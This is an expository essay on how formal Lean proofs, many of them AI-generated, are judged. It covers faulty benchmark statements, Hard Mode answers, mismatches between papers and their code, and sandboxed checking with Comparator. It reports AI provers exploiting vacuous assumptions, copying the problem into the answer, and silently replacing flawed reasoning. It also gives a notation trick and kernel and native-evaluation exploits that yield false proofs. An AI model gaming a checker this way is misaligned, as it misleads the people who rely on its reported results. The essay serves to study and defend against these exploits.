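The assumption `hf` covers k = 0 as well as the positive numbers. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The assumption therefore implies 0 = 1, which proves the conclusion without any number theory. The organiser has to restrict both the assumption and the conclusion to positive numbers. If only the assumption changed, the conclusion would still require 0 to divide f(0), which needn't be true.

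Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce a proof in which an AI model used a contradiction of this kind. An early CombiBench statement about an infinite periodic word included an assumption meant to make N the word's shortest period. The assumption ruled out every smaller period, including 0. But every word has period 0 in Lean, so the assumption could never hold, and the model derived a contradiction from it.

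A gap in the conclusion is just as useful to an entrant. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime factor p of 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of the prime p.) The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312, so an entrant can choose p = 1, for which the subgroup contains only the identity and the claim is trivial.

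### Problems that ask for an answer

In many competition problems, contestants must find an answer, such as a maximum or the set of all solutions, and prove it correct. Myers noted that all five non-geometry problems at the 2025 IMO were of this type. A theorem needs a definite conclusion, so the organiser has to decide where in the formal statement the answer goes.

The easiest choice is to write the answer into the theorem. Lean users call this Easy Mode. In Hard Mode, which Myers prefers to call standard mode because students work that way, the entrant has to supply the answer too. He illustrates it with a problem based on Fermat's Last Theorem: find every n for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Slightly rearranged, his version is:

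```
def answer : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem result (n : ℕ) :
    n ∈ answer ↔ ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧ x ^ n + y ^ n = z ^ n := by
  sorry
```

An entrant should replace the first `sorry` with {1, 2} and the second with a proof. But they could instead define `answer` as the set of all n for which such x, y and z exist. The two sides of the theorem would then be the same by definition, and a one-word proof would pass. Myers concludes that a person has to inspect the answer, because no general rule would let a program recognise a genuine one. A machine can therefore fully score a Hard Mode contest only if the organiser limits it to problems whose answers have a fixed form, such as whole numbers written in digits.

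Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, observed AI provers copying the problem into the answer in this way. To make research on Hard Mode possible, they had experts rewrite the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a widely used benchmark, and the 149 problems of FIMO, which come from IMO shortlists. Two experts worked on each problem independently. About 195 of the miniF2F problems and 70 of the FIMO problems needed an answer.

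The team then ran Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-source prover, with 32 attempts per problem. It solved 215 of the 244 original miniF2F statements and 57 of the Hard Mode versions. Some of those 57 had no answer to find. When a general language model, GPT-OSS-120B, first worked out the answer and wrote it into the statement, the prover solved 201.

The drop from 215 to 57 exaggerates the difficulty of finding answers. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the prover's lack of training on statements with two gaps, and adding a second model to find the answers nearly removed it. That model found every answer in miniF2F, although it may have seen the problems in training. On PutnamBench, which uses harder problems from a North American university competition, it found 293 of 340 answers, but the combined system proved only 19 of the 340 results. The proof was the harder part for these systems, and hiding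 the answer made less difference to the total score, with 36 problems solved in Hard Mode and 43 in Easy Mode.

A stronger reason for Hard Mode is that people often lose part of the problem when they write the answer into the formal statement. In *Meta IMO result*, a forum thread that Sid opened in 2022, Buzzard describes a problem where the task was to find the smallest N with a certain property. The Lean version required only a proof that N ≥ 19. A computer proved this by checking that 1 to 18 fail, without having to show that 19 works. Experts working with Liu and colleagues repaired about 15 errors in miniF2F and 20 in FIMO. In each set, eight of the errors involved a maximum or minimum where the statement didn't require a proof that the value could be attained.

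Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* includes the answer in each formal statement and labels it, so a reader can at least see what a student would have had to find. For the 2024 IMO, people wrote the formal statements for AlphaProof, but the system had to find the answers itself. According to Jason Rute, who took part in Myers's forum discussion, it got candidate answers from the language model Gemini and tried both to prove and to disprove each one. Wrong candidates usually failed quickly, so the system could concentrate on the rest.

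### Conventions and a shared version

Joseph Myers chaired the committee that selected the problems for the 2024 IMO. His conventions for stating IMO problems in Lean have a simple main principle: the formal statement should require everything that the original required of a student, and give away nothing that the student had to find. Most of the detail concerns the traps described above:

- Variables use the ordinary number types, with a separate assumption such as `0 < n` where the problem calls for a positive integer.
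- If a function is defined only for positive numbers, its type should reflect this, so that nobody has to reason about its values elsewhere.
- Solvers should not have to prove anything about junk values. If a problem divides by some quantity, the statement includes the assumption that this quantity isn't zero.
- Standard concepts use Mathlib's definitions. If one is missing, people should add it to Mathlib before the contest.

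Competent people still disagree about how to apply such principles. An AIME problem from 1990 asks for the positive solution, 13, of an equation with three fractions. The original miniF2F version included the assumptions that the denominators are nonzero. Ospanov and colleagues deleted these assumptions as an unfair hint because the students' text did not contain them. Under Myers's convention, the assumptions belong in the statement because an equation containing a fraction already implies them. The theorem is true either way, but in the revised version an entrant must also rule out three values of x at which a denominator is zero and Lean treats the fraction as zero, which the students did not have to do.

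*Suggested formalization conventions* (Myers, 2025) argues that results are easier to compare when all entrants use the same independently written formal statements, which is one reason to have a single version of each problem. Myers also wants the conventions published well in advance, so that developers can prepare practice problems in the same style and nobody gains an advantage by happening to share the organiser's preferences. His proposal doesn't extend to tools that assist with research, which should cope with whatever style a mathematician uses.

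A shared text does not settle which version of Mathlib to use. An AI system trained on an older version has learned that version's theorem names and may do worse with a newer one. But a recent version lets every entrant use what others have added to the library. Myers suggests that the rules could name a recent version shortly before the contest starts, which would favour systems that can adapt.

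Style also affects how quickly an organiser can write a formal statement. Google DeepMind did not have a Lean statement of Problem 5 ready on the day it received the 2024 problems. Myers blames its practice of fitting everything into one theorem, with the problem's definitions turned into assumptions. He considers the problem straightforward to state with separate definitions. Google still preferred the single-theorem style for its own benchmark, because miniF2F uses it.

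To catch mistakes, Myers recommends a checklist of common traps and several reviewers who compare the English and the Lean word by word in both directions. Formalising a known solution is the best test, though it takes a lot of work for many problems in geometry and combinatorics. It will expose a false statement, and it may expose one that is too easy if most of the human argument turns out to be unnecessary. The English text needs checking as well. In a 1971 problem, the paper given to students specified a non-empty finite set, but the official IMO website's copy omits "non-empty", which makes the empty set a solution.

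In the 2022 discussion, Myers also proposed that if a formal statement later turned out to be wrong or to reveal too much, every entrant who had used it would score zero on that problem. This would give entrants a reason to check the statements beforehand, but it would be harsh on someone who proved in good faith what the organiser had asked for.

### How often benchmark statements were wrong

miniF2F contains 488 problems, half for development and half for testing. People have examined it repeatedly, with very different results. Liu and colleagues' experts repaired about 15 statements while rewriting the test half. Ospanov and colleagues changed more than 300 of the 488. Among these they found 16 that were impossible to prove, or about 3%, including one with a missing pair of brackets. Most of the other changes restored difficulty that an earlier version had removed, for example by dropping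 part of the conclusion. So the error rate is anywhere from 3% to over 60%, depending on how closely one thinks a formal statement should follow the original.

The corrections raised scores on some problems and lowered them on others. Ospanov and colleagues produced a simplified version, in which the English and the Lean match but both may contain the answer, and a competition version closer to the original contests. Goedel-V2, the strongest prover they tested, fell from 82.0% on the original test set to 74.2% on the simplified version and 72.5% on the competition version. On the simplified version, it solved 8 of the 13 test problems that had been impossible. But on 45 problems that the old statements had made much too easy, it solved 36, down from 42.

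Ammanamanchi and colleagues took a cheaper approach and used programs to search 13 versions of five benchmarks. The programs look for concrete counterexamples, try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, and flag operations such as division when they can't establish that the divisor is non-zero. They produced 4,833 findings, many of them only warnings. For 398, there was a machine-checked certificate that the statement was defective. These are some of the results:

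| Version | Problems | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 13 |
| Same version after later fixes | 488 | 6 |
| miniF2F-v2, each of its two versions | 488 | 8 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 0 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 1 |
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 208 |

ProverBench's figure is high mainly because of 199 findings about axioms, which let a solver cite a claim instead of proving it. The search for counterexamples found three of the eight defects in miniF2F-v2, which is surprising because Ospanov and colleagues, who produced that version, state that they supply a formal proof of every theorem. Both results can't be right about the same file, so the two teams may have checked different releases.

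A benchmark can have a low count in this table and still be unfaithful. Harmonic's version of miniF2F has no certified defects, but it reduces one problem, about a newly defined operation, to the equation 2⁶ + 6² = 100. That statement is true, so the programs have nothing to flag, and finding what is missing requires comparing it with the English.

Language models can make that comparison, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known errors or corrections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. GPT-5.2 detected 91%, with only 24% of its alarms correct. Both models are now well behind the best available. Even with these error rates, they could reduce the number of statements an expert has to read, but they could not replace the expert.

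Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that provers scored lower on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises, after people corrected the statements that were too weak. The team also corrected 20 unprovable problems from four benchmarks by hand. One prover then solved three of them and another solved two, though neither could have solved any of the originals. Unprovable problems lower an overall score and weakened ones raise it, so the score can hide both effects.

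Correcting a benchmark also breaks comparisons with earlier results. By late 2022, contributors had made about 40 fixes to miniF2F. One of them, Albert Jiang, pointed out in the forum discussion that published papers had used the first version. Several versions now circulate, and papers often don't specify which one they used.

These errors matter more as provers improve. Of the 244 test problems in the original miniF2F, 13 are impossible, so the highest honest score is 94.7%. According to Liu and colleagues, Seed-Prover, a 2025 system that revises its proofs using feedback from Lean, had already reached the ceiling of miniF2F and solved more than half of PutnamBench. AxiomProver has since earned a perfect score in Lean on the 2026 IMO, so if the best systems can't solve a problem on an olympiad-level benchmark, its statement may well be faulty.

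PutnamBench had 660 hand-written problems when Liu and colleagues used it, with separate rankings for entrants who receive the answers and those who don't. The two large audits covered neither PutnamBench nor Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of Lean statements of open problems. Statements of open problems are harder to check because there is usually no known solution to formalise. A mistake may first come to light when a prover solves the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, Harmonic's system, solved a version of Paul Erdős's problem 124 that was weaker than he had intended, a difference nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

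Some open problems also need definitions that Mathlib lacks. In November 2026, Buzzard described on Xena a proposed addition to Formal Conjectures that states the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and a mistake in any definition in that code could change what a proof would establish.

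## When the entrant writes the statement

In a contest, the organiser writes one formal statement and every entrant works from it. People who announce a solution to an open problem often write the statement, the definitions and the proof themselves. At the end of 2025, Rute noted in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025) that amateurs had begun to offer Lean code as evidence for their proofs. Professional mathematicians working outside their own fields were also having AI convert their arguments to Lean, some without knowing the language. The kernel's acceptance of such code is weak evidence for the claimed result until somebody has worked out what the code proves.

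OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows how much of this work there can be. The company published 722 papers by an internal AI model on 372 problems and withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Kevin Buzzard explains on Xena that the three had no Lean code and were withdrawn because of a sign error. About 290 of the results came with code, but in about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

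OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before it had finished some of the formalisations. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a 1960 question in commutative algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Other gaps are smaller. Kaplansky's direct-finiteness conjecture is that ab = 1 implies ba = 1 in a certain kind of algebra built from a group. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, notes that the Lean statement of OpenAI's counterexample to it omits a further consequence about the group, and that a companion paper on torsion-free groups has no formalisation.

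Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, recommend distinguishing between the proposition in the Lean code, the theorem in the paper, and the achievement described in the announcement. Their audit covers ten results that OpenAI published in August, but the distinction is just as useful for the October release.

### A different theorem or a different proof

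Critics of AI-generated Lean code make two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that the formal theorem differs from the one the claimant announced, in which case Lean may not support the announced result at all. The second is that the formal proof differs from the one in the paper. This is no reason to doubt the theorem, because a Lean proof of the right statement shows that the theorem is true even if the paper's argument is wrong.

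Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an elementary example of a changed proof. They asked ChatGPT to write up a faulty argument in Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and the argument factored this polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factorization, and Lean accepted it, so the user had a verified theorem even though the original argument was still wrong.

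This is a predictable result of autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, when the only test of success is that Lean accepts the output. If the system keeps revising its proof until it passes, nothing requires it to preserve the original reasoning, and it has to replace any reasoning that is wrong.

Both kinds of gap appear in a release from December 2026. OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also matches the standard sphere in the stricter sense that calculus requires. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal theorem is the negation of the conjecture, which needs only one counterexample. The papers claim infinitely many. The lead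 paper also distinguishes its spheres using an invariant from Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof uses a count of monopoles.

OpenAI discloses both differences in its notes. Readers who only want to know whether the conjecture is false can rely on the Lean proof, but anyone who wants to use the lead paper's method, or its claim about infinitely many spheres, has to wait for specialists to read the papers.

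### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that "blows up", meaning it stops being smooth after a finite time. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean code with the paper and found that they differ.

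Their first example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a differential equation with a given function F on one side. The paper bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem needs them up to order m + 5. Both arguments split F into waves of different frequencies and use the extra derivatives to make an infinite sum converge. In the paper, the terms shrink with the cube of the frequency, the smallest whole power that works in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the fourth power, so it needs one more derivative.

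The second example is an estimate involving pressure. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of the fluid's velocity, while the Lean version also involves a measure of how sharply the velocity changes and does not imply the paper's bound. The paper's proof cites a theorem from the literature about an operator called the Riesz transform, whereas the Lean proof uses an easier case of that theorem and some additional steps. Presumably the easier case was also less work to formalise.

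These mismatches don't cast doubt on the theorem. F is smooth, so it has as many derivatives as needed, and the Lean proof doesn't use the paper's sharper estimates. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, only that it needs the same peer review as any other paper.

But the distinction between the two complaints depends on what the reader wants. For a mathematician who wants to cite Lemma 8.6 in other work, the lemma is the result that matters, and Lean has checked only a weaker version of it.

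### Can anyone guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook that takes a polynomial p with integer coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is trivial if n exists, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then r is undefined and the statement doesn't refer to any number.

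Take p = x + y − n. For every n there is a solution, x = n and y = 0, so the textbook's number doesn't exist. A careless translation compiles anyway. This is a shortened version of theirs:

```
import Mathlib

noncomputable def leastN : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (leastN + 1)

theorem square_r : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore sets `leastN` to 0 and `r` to 1. This 0 is another of the default values that cause trouble in contest problems.

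To translate such passages reliably, a system would have to know whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this for all polynomials with nine or more unknowns x₁, …, xₖ. The proof uses the classical result that, for any program, there is a polynomial for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. Deciding whether n exists then means deciding whether the program runs forever on some input. Even an oracle that could determine whether the program halts on any one input would not settle this, because there are infinitely many inputs to check. More elaborate versions of the textbook's definition lead to even harder problems.

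The paper seems to have drawn no published reply, but its theorem has limited consequences for a judge. It rules out a translator that handles every possible text and always gives an answer, but not one that sometimes declines to answer. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer human translators, who have no general method for these cases either.

A translator can also avoid the problem by translating the definition more carefully. Lean has another function for the smallest number with a given property, `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that such a number exists. The translator doesn't need to know whether n exists, but the code won't compile without `sorry` until somebody proves that it does, and the kernel can check that proof.

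The practical record is more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who looked at the results. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that, for an algebraic geometry book, the system had proved exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems. These complaints were about the statements themselves, so the fact that the code passed the kernel did not answer them.

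### The Connes rigidity dispute

One of OpenAI's ten results from August 2026 was a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators, called a group von Neumann algebra, from an infinite group. Very different groups can give the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens among groups that have both the ICC property and property (T). OpenAI's formal theorem is that there is an infinite family of such groups, no two of them isomorphic, whose algebras are all isomorphic.

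A claim like this depends on its definitions. If the code defined property (T) too weakly, or counted two algebras as isomorphic too readily, a counterexample would be easy to find but irrelevant to the conjecture.

J. L. Nielsen argued that the disproof was invalid. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, shared the abstract of Nielsen's paper in September. Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and reported that it failed in two independent ways. Nielsen formalised both obstructions in Lean, without any `sorry`, and concluded that the conjecture remained open.

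So each side had Lean code that compiled. If Lean is consistent, it can't prove both a statement and its negation, so Nielsen's code cannot have refuted the formal theorem that OpenAI proved. The objection could succeed only if OpenAI's definitions fail to express the intended mathematics. To test any dispute of this form, the critic can import the claimant's definitions unchanged and try to prove the negation of the claimant's theorem. If that works, the critic has found a bug in Lean; otherwise, people have to compare the definitions.

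Other mathematical work settled whether the conjecture is true. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, had constructed two explicit groups that refute it. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, also gives an explicit pair. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that, given Zhou's result, refuting the conjecture no longer depends on OpenAI's argument. Nielsen's conclusion that the conjecture remains open is therefore wrong.

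This doesn't fully answer the objection to OpenAI's own code. Zhou's paper gives two groups rather than an infinite family, so it doesn't reproduce OpenAI's stronger theorem. In their audit, Sienicki and Sienicki found only one assessment of this result, which was that the construction is sound. MathWorld, an online reference work, includes the infinite family, but they treat such entries as weaker evidence than mathematicians' use of a proof. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an archive of formalised mathematics, lists a formalisation of Zhou's counterexample, but this formalisation is conditional, meaning that it rests on assumptions the code doesn't prove.

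Critics can also make transcription mistakes. Another of the ten results uses the probability that an event fails, which the paper marks with a bar over the event's symbol. For an early review, the reviewers used text that software had extracted from the PDF. The bar was missing from that text, so they objected to a formula that wasn't in the paper. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset version.

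### When a proof is evidence for the definitions

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups. They form several infinite families, plus 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Axiom has announced a Lean proof. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the new definitions carefully. He remarks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

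This makes sense for many possible mistakes. Suppose a typing error in the definition of one sporadic group produced some other group. The real one would then be missing from the list, so the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and could not be proved. An accepted proof therefore rules out this mistake.

Other mistakes in the statement would not prevent a proof. If the definitions of two sporadic groups were swapped, the list would be the same and the proof would still work, though both names would be wrong. The theorem could also still be proved if the list had an extra entry, unless the statement also requires every group on the list to be simple. In the worst case, one entry might be so loosely defined that every finite simple group satisfied it, which would make the theorem trivial.

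A proof is therefore evidence against mistakes that make a theorem false, but not against those that make it easy. As a rough example, suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the definitions are right, a 10% chance of a mistake that makes the theorem false, and a 10% chance of one that makes it easy. A strong system can't prove the theorem if it is false, but almost certainly will if it is easy. If the system would prove a known theorem 90% of the time from the right definitions, a successful proof raises the reader's confidence in the definitions to about 88%. If it would solve an open problem only 20% of the time from the right definitions, a successful proof lowers that confidence to about 62%.

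Buzzard's remark is about a theorem that mathematicians already accept, which is the favourable case. Many of the announcements of 2026 are less favourable because they are about claimed counterexamples to open problems. In a disproof, the dangerous mistakes are those that make the formal version of the conjecture false. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to "disprove" if the formal statement doesn't exclude zero.

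It also matters who wrote the definitions, and when. If an AI system can change them while it looks for a proof, it is more likely to end up with a version that happens to be easy. Reading the proof helps detect this. A very short proof of a famous conjecture is a warning sign, as it was for Erdős's problem 124. A long proof gives only limited reassurance, since AI provers can write long proofs of easy statements.

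The proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of supporting code, and it has no proof that would count as evidence in the code's favour. It needs that much code partly because Mathlib lacks the cycle class map, which connects the conjecture's geometry with its algebra.

### What a judge should ask for

A judge should freeze the formal statement and all the definitions it uses before accepting any proof. For a well-known problem, the statement can come from a public collection such as Formal Conjectures. If the claimant has to write a new statement, it should go in a separate file with `sorry` in place of the proof, so reviewers can read it on its own. If the claimant later changes a definition, reviewers have to recheck everything that depends on it.

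As in a contest, the statement should use Mathlib's reviewed definitions wherever they exist. For the rest, the judge needs a complete list of what to read. A program can produce one by starting from the statement and following each reference until it reaches Mathlib. The proofs of supporting theorems don't need reading, which is why a judge of the classification would have to read 5,600 lines and not 250,000. At 100 lines an hour, that would still take one specialist 56 hours.

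If a paper accompanies the code, its authors should say which parts Lean has checked. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) does this well, with a table that matches the formalised statements in the paper to the Lean theorems that prove them and describes any difference in form. The accompanying text explains, for example, that a formal definition requires a degree of at least 7 where the paper requires 5, which makes no difference because every random graph in the paper has a larger degree. It also identifies part of a lemma that nobody formalised because the Lean proof doesn't need it. Such a table lets a reader assess both complaints, about the theorem and about the proof, without searching the code.

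A judge who only reads the definitions will miss some mistakes, so the judge should also ask for Lean proofs that they give the right answers in known cases. For example, the smallest sporadic group should have 7,920 elements, and a definition of property (T) should include all finite groups and exclude the integers. These tests work best when they check both what a definition includes and what it excludes, because a definition that is too loose will pass any test of inclusion alone.

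For the Hodge conjecture, a judge could set a more demanding test by asking for a Lean proof, from the proposed definitions, of the first substantial case, which Solomon Lefschetz proved in the 1920s. This would take considerable work, but it would give the statement some of the support that the classification gets from its proof. The judge would also need a negative test, such as a proof that the cycle class map does not reach every class in some familiar space.

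## Running the proof checker on entries that may exploit it

Once the judge has a trusted statement, someone has to run the entrant's file. Lean is also a programming language, and compiling a file runs the tactics and other programs in it. These programs can delete files or alter the judge's copy of the problem. Buzzard recounts on Xena that he put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine, before he tried to compile it.

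People who trust each other need much less checking. In the usual editor, two blue check marks appear beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof, and The Lean Language Reference describes this as sufficient for everyday work. But the marks also appear when a result the theorem relies on contains a `sorry`. A malicious program can also add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it through the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by replaying the stored proofs through the kernel, but it relies on the stored files being well formed, and an attacker can craft files that aren't.

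### The procedure, step by step

Comparator is a program for judging proofs from people or AI systems that may be trying to cheat. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, launched it in June 2026. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the program's documentation, the AIMO team gave feedback on the design, and the aim was to let contests on Kaggle score Lean proofs by language models. The organiser writes a challenge file, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and lists the axioms that entrants may use. The entrant supplies a solution file with the same theorems and their proofs. The judge then proceeds as follows:

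1. Start from a clean copy of the problem. LeanEval, a public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, copies only the entrant's proof files into a fresh workspace. It ignores any challenge file or build settings that came with them, so an entrant can't replace the question. The judge must not have compiled the solution before, because that run could already have tampered with the challenge.
2. Compile the solution in a sandbox. The build can read the judge's files but can write to hardly anything outside its own build folder. This contains destructive code, and a proof with errors fails here.
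3. Export the result, which means writing out every definition, theorem and proof object as data. The later steps use only this data, outside the sandbox, so the entrant's programs can no longer interfere.
4. Compare the theorem in the solution with the one in the challenge, including every definition that either uses, however indirectly. This catches an entrant who has proved something else.
5. List the axioms behind the proof and reject any that the organiser did not permit. An unfinished proof fails at this step because `sorry` counts as an axiom.
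6. Run the exported proofs through the kernel again, and preferably through several independent kernels. This catches invalid proofs and any theorems that bypassed the kernel during compilation. With several kernels, it also catches a bug that affects only some of them.

Comparing the theorems as text would not be enough for the fourth step. Suppose the challenge asks for a natural number whose square is 2. There isn't one, but an entrant could submit this:

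```
import Mathlib

local notation (priority := high) "ℕ" => ℝ

theorem goal : ∃ n : ℕ, n * n = 2 :=
  ⟨Real.sqrt 2, Real.mul_self_sqrt (by norm_num)⟩
```

The third line makes the symbol ℕ stand for the real numbers, so the theorem is true and the proof is valid. The theorem's text matches the challenge exactly. In the exported data, however, the challenge theorem refers to natural numbers and the submitted theorem refers to real numbers, so Comparator rejects the solution.

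Comparator can't check whether the challenge itself is right, so Karazoupis's imitation of Goldbach's conjecture passed. It also doesn't stop the Hard Mode trick of copying the problem into the answer, so its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, of every answer an entrant supplies.

Since October 2026, Lean's build tool, Lake, has had a simpler command, `lake check`, for projects without a challenge file. It exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stand-alone version of the official kernel. A passing result shows that the proofs are valid, but not that they prove what an organiser asked for. With the `--paranoid` option, the command also runs the four additional kernels and a version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. According to the manual, judges of possibly malicious entries should run Comparator with the same option.

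### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

At first, Comparator's strictest procedure used only the official kernel, as an earlier edition of The Lean Language Reference noted. The events of July 2026 showed why this was a weakness.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule: halve a number if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. The conjecture is that repeating this from any positive whole number always leads to 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

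The proof was invalid. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement from which every other statement follows, and reported the bug as issue #14576. The Lean developers had a fix one hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

The bug involved inductive types, which define a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the tree type appears inside another type, the list. To process a nested definition, the kernel constructs an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its data used, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the entrant had put there. An entrant could therefore hide an invalid expression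 there and derive a contradiction, which the fix prevents by making the kernel check the expression.

Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered this, because an earlier stage of processing rejects the invalid expression. The exploit used a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura called this misguided because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

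The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator with the official kernel alone would also have accepted the proof, because the faulty definition survived the export. Nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but the old version wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, which extract one component from a structured object. Jeremy Chen had already reported this second bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so a judge with an up-to-date nanoda could have rejected the disproof on the day it appeared.

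A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its code for inductive types was translated from the official kernel's and had the same bug. Using several checkers protects a judge only where their code was written independently.

It is unclear how the proof came to combine two bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested that AI models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

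### The bug hunt that followed

Other bugs were found in the same weeks. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July, three days before the Collatz proof. The bug did not endanger judges who used Comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), because the attacking program had to run in the same process as the kernel. After the Collatz proof, Daniel Selsam, who co-founded the IMO Grand Challenge and now works at OpenAI, helped the Lean FRO search for more bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity.

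*Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes for the 10 August release, lists 12 changes to the kernel. Five fix definite soundness bugs, which could let through a false theorem, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Only two of these bugs, including the Collatz bug, could have got a false proof past Comparator running just the official kernel. Exporting the proof blocked the others. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all the bugs found by the search with OpenAI's system.

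Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on the proof assistant Isabelle for decades, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared storing proof objects for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. De Moura reported nanoda's success two days later. People had gone looking for those bugs, rather than finding them in a submitted proof, but they show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses.

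Paulson's other criticism is harder to answer. In Isabelle and HOL Light, developers construct recursive data types and functions from a few basic principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles such types directly, so it is larger and has more places for a bug like the one behind the Collatz proof. Lean's developers appear to accept part of this, since they are now simplifying the kernel's logic. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes his tool for constructing any inductive type Lean allows from five basic ones, with proofs that the result behaves as it should.

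### A false proof that the axiom list exposed

In September the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, complete with blue check marks. It relied on native evaluation, not a kernel bug. Native evaluation lets a Lean proof settle a calculation by running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel work through it, and Lean records the result as an extra axiom. This is sound only if the compiled code agrees with Lean's logical definitions.

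Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, explains that the definition and the compiled code gave different results for a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and from this contradiction it could prove anything.

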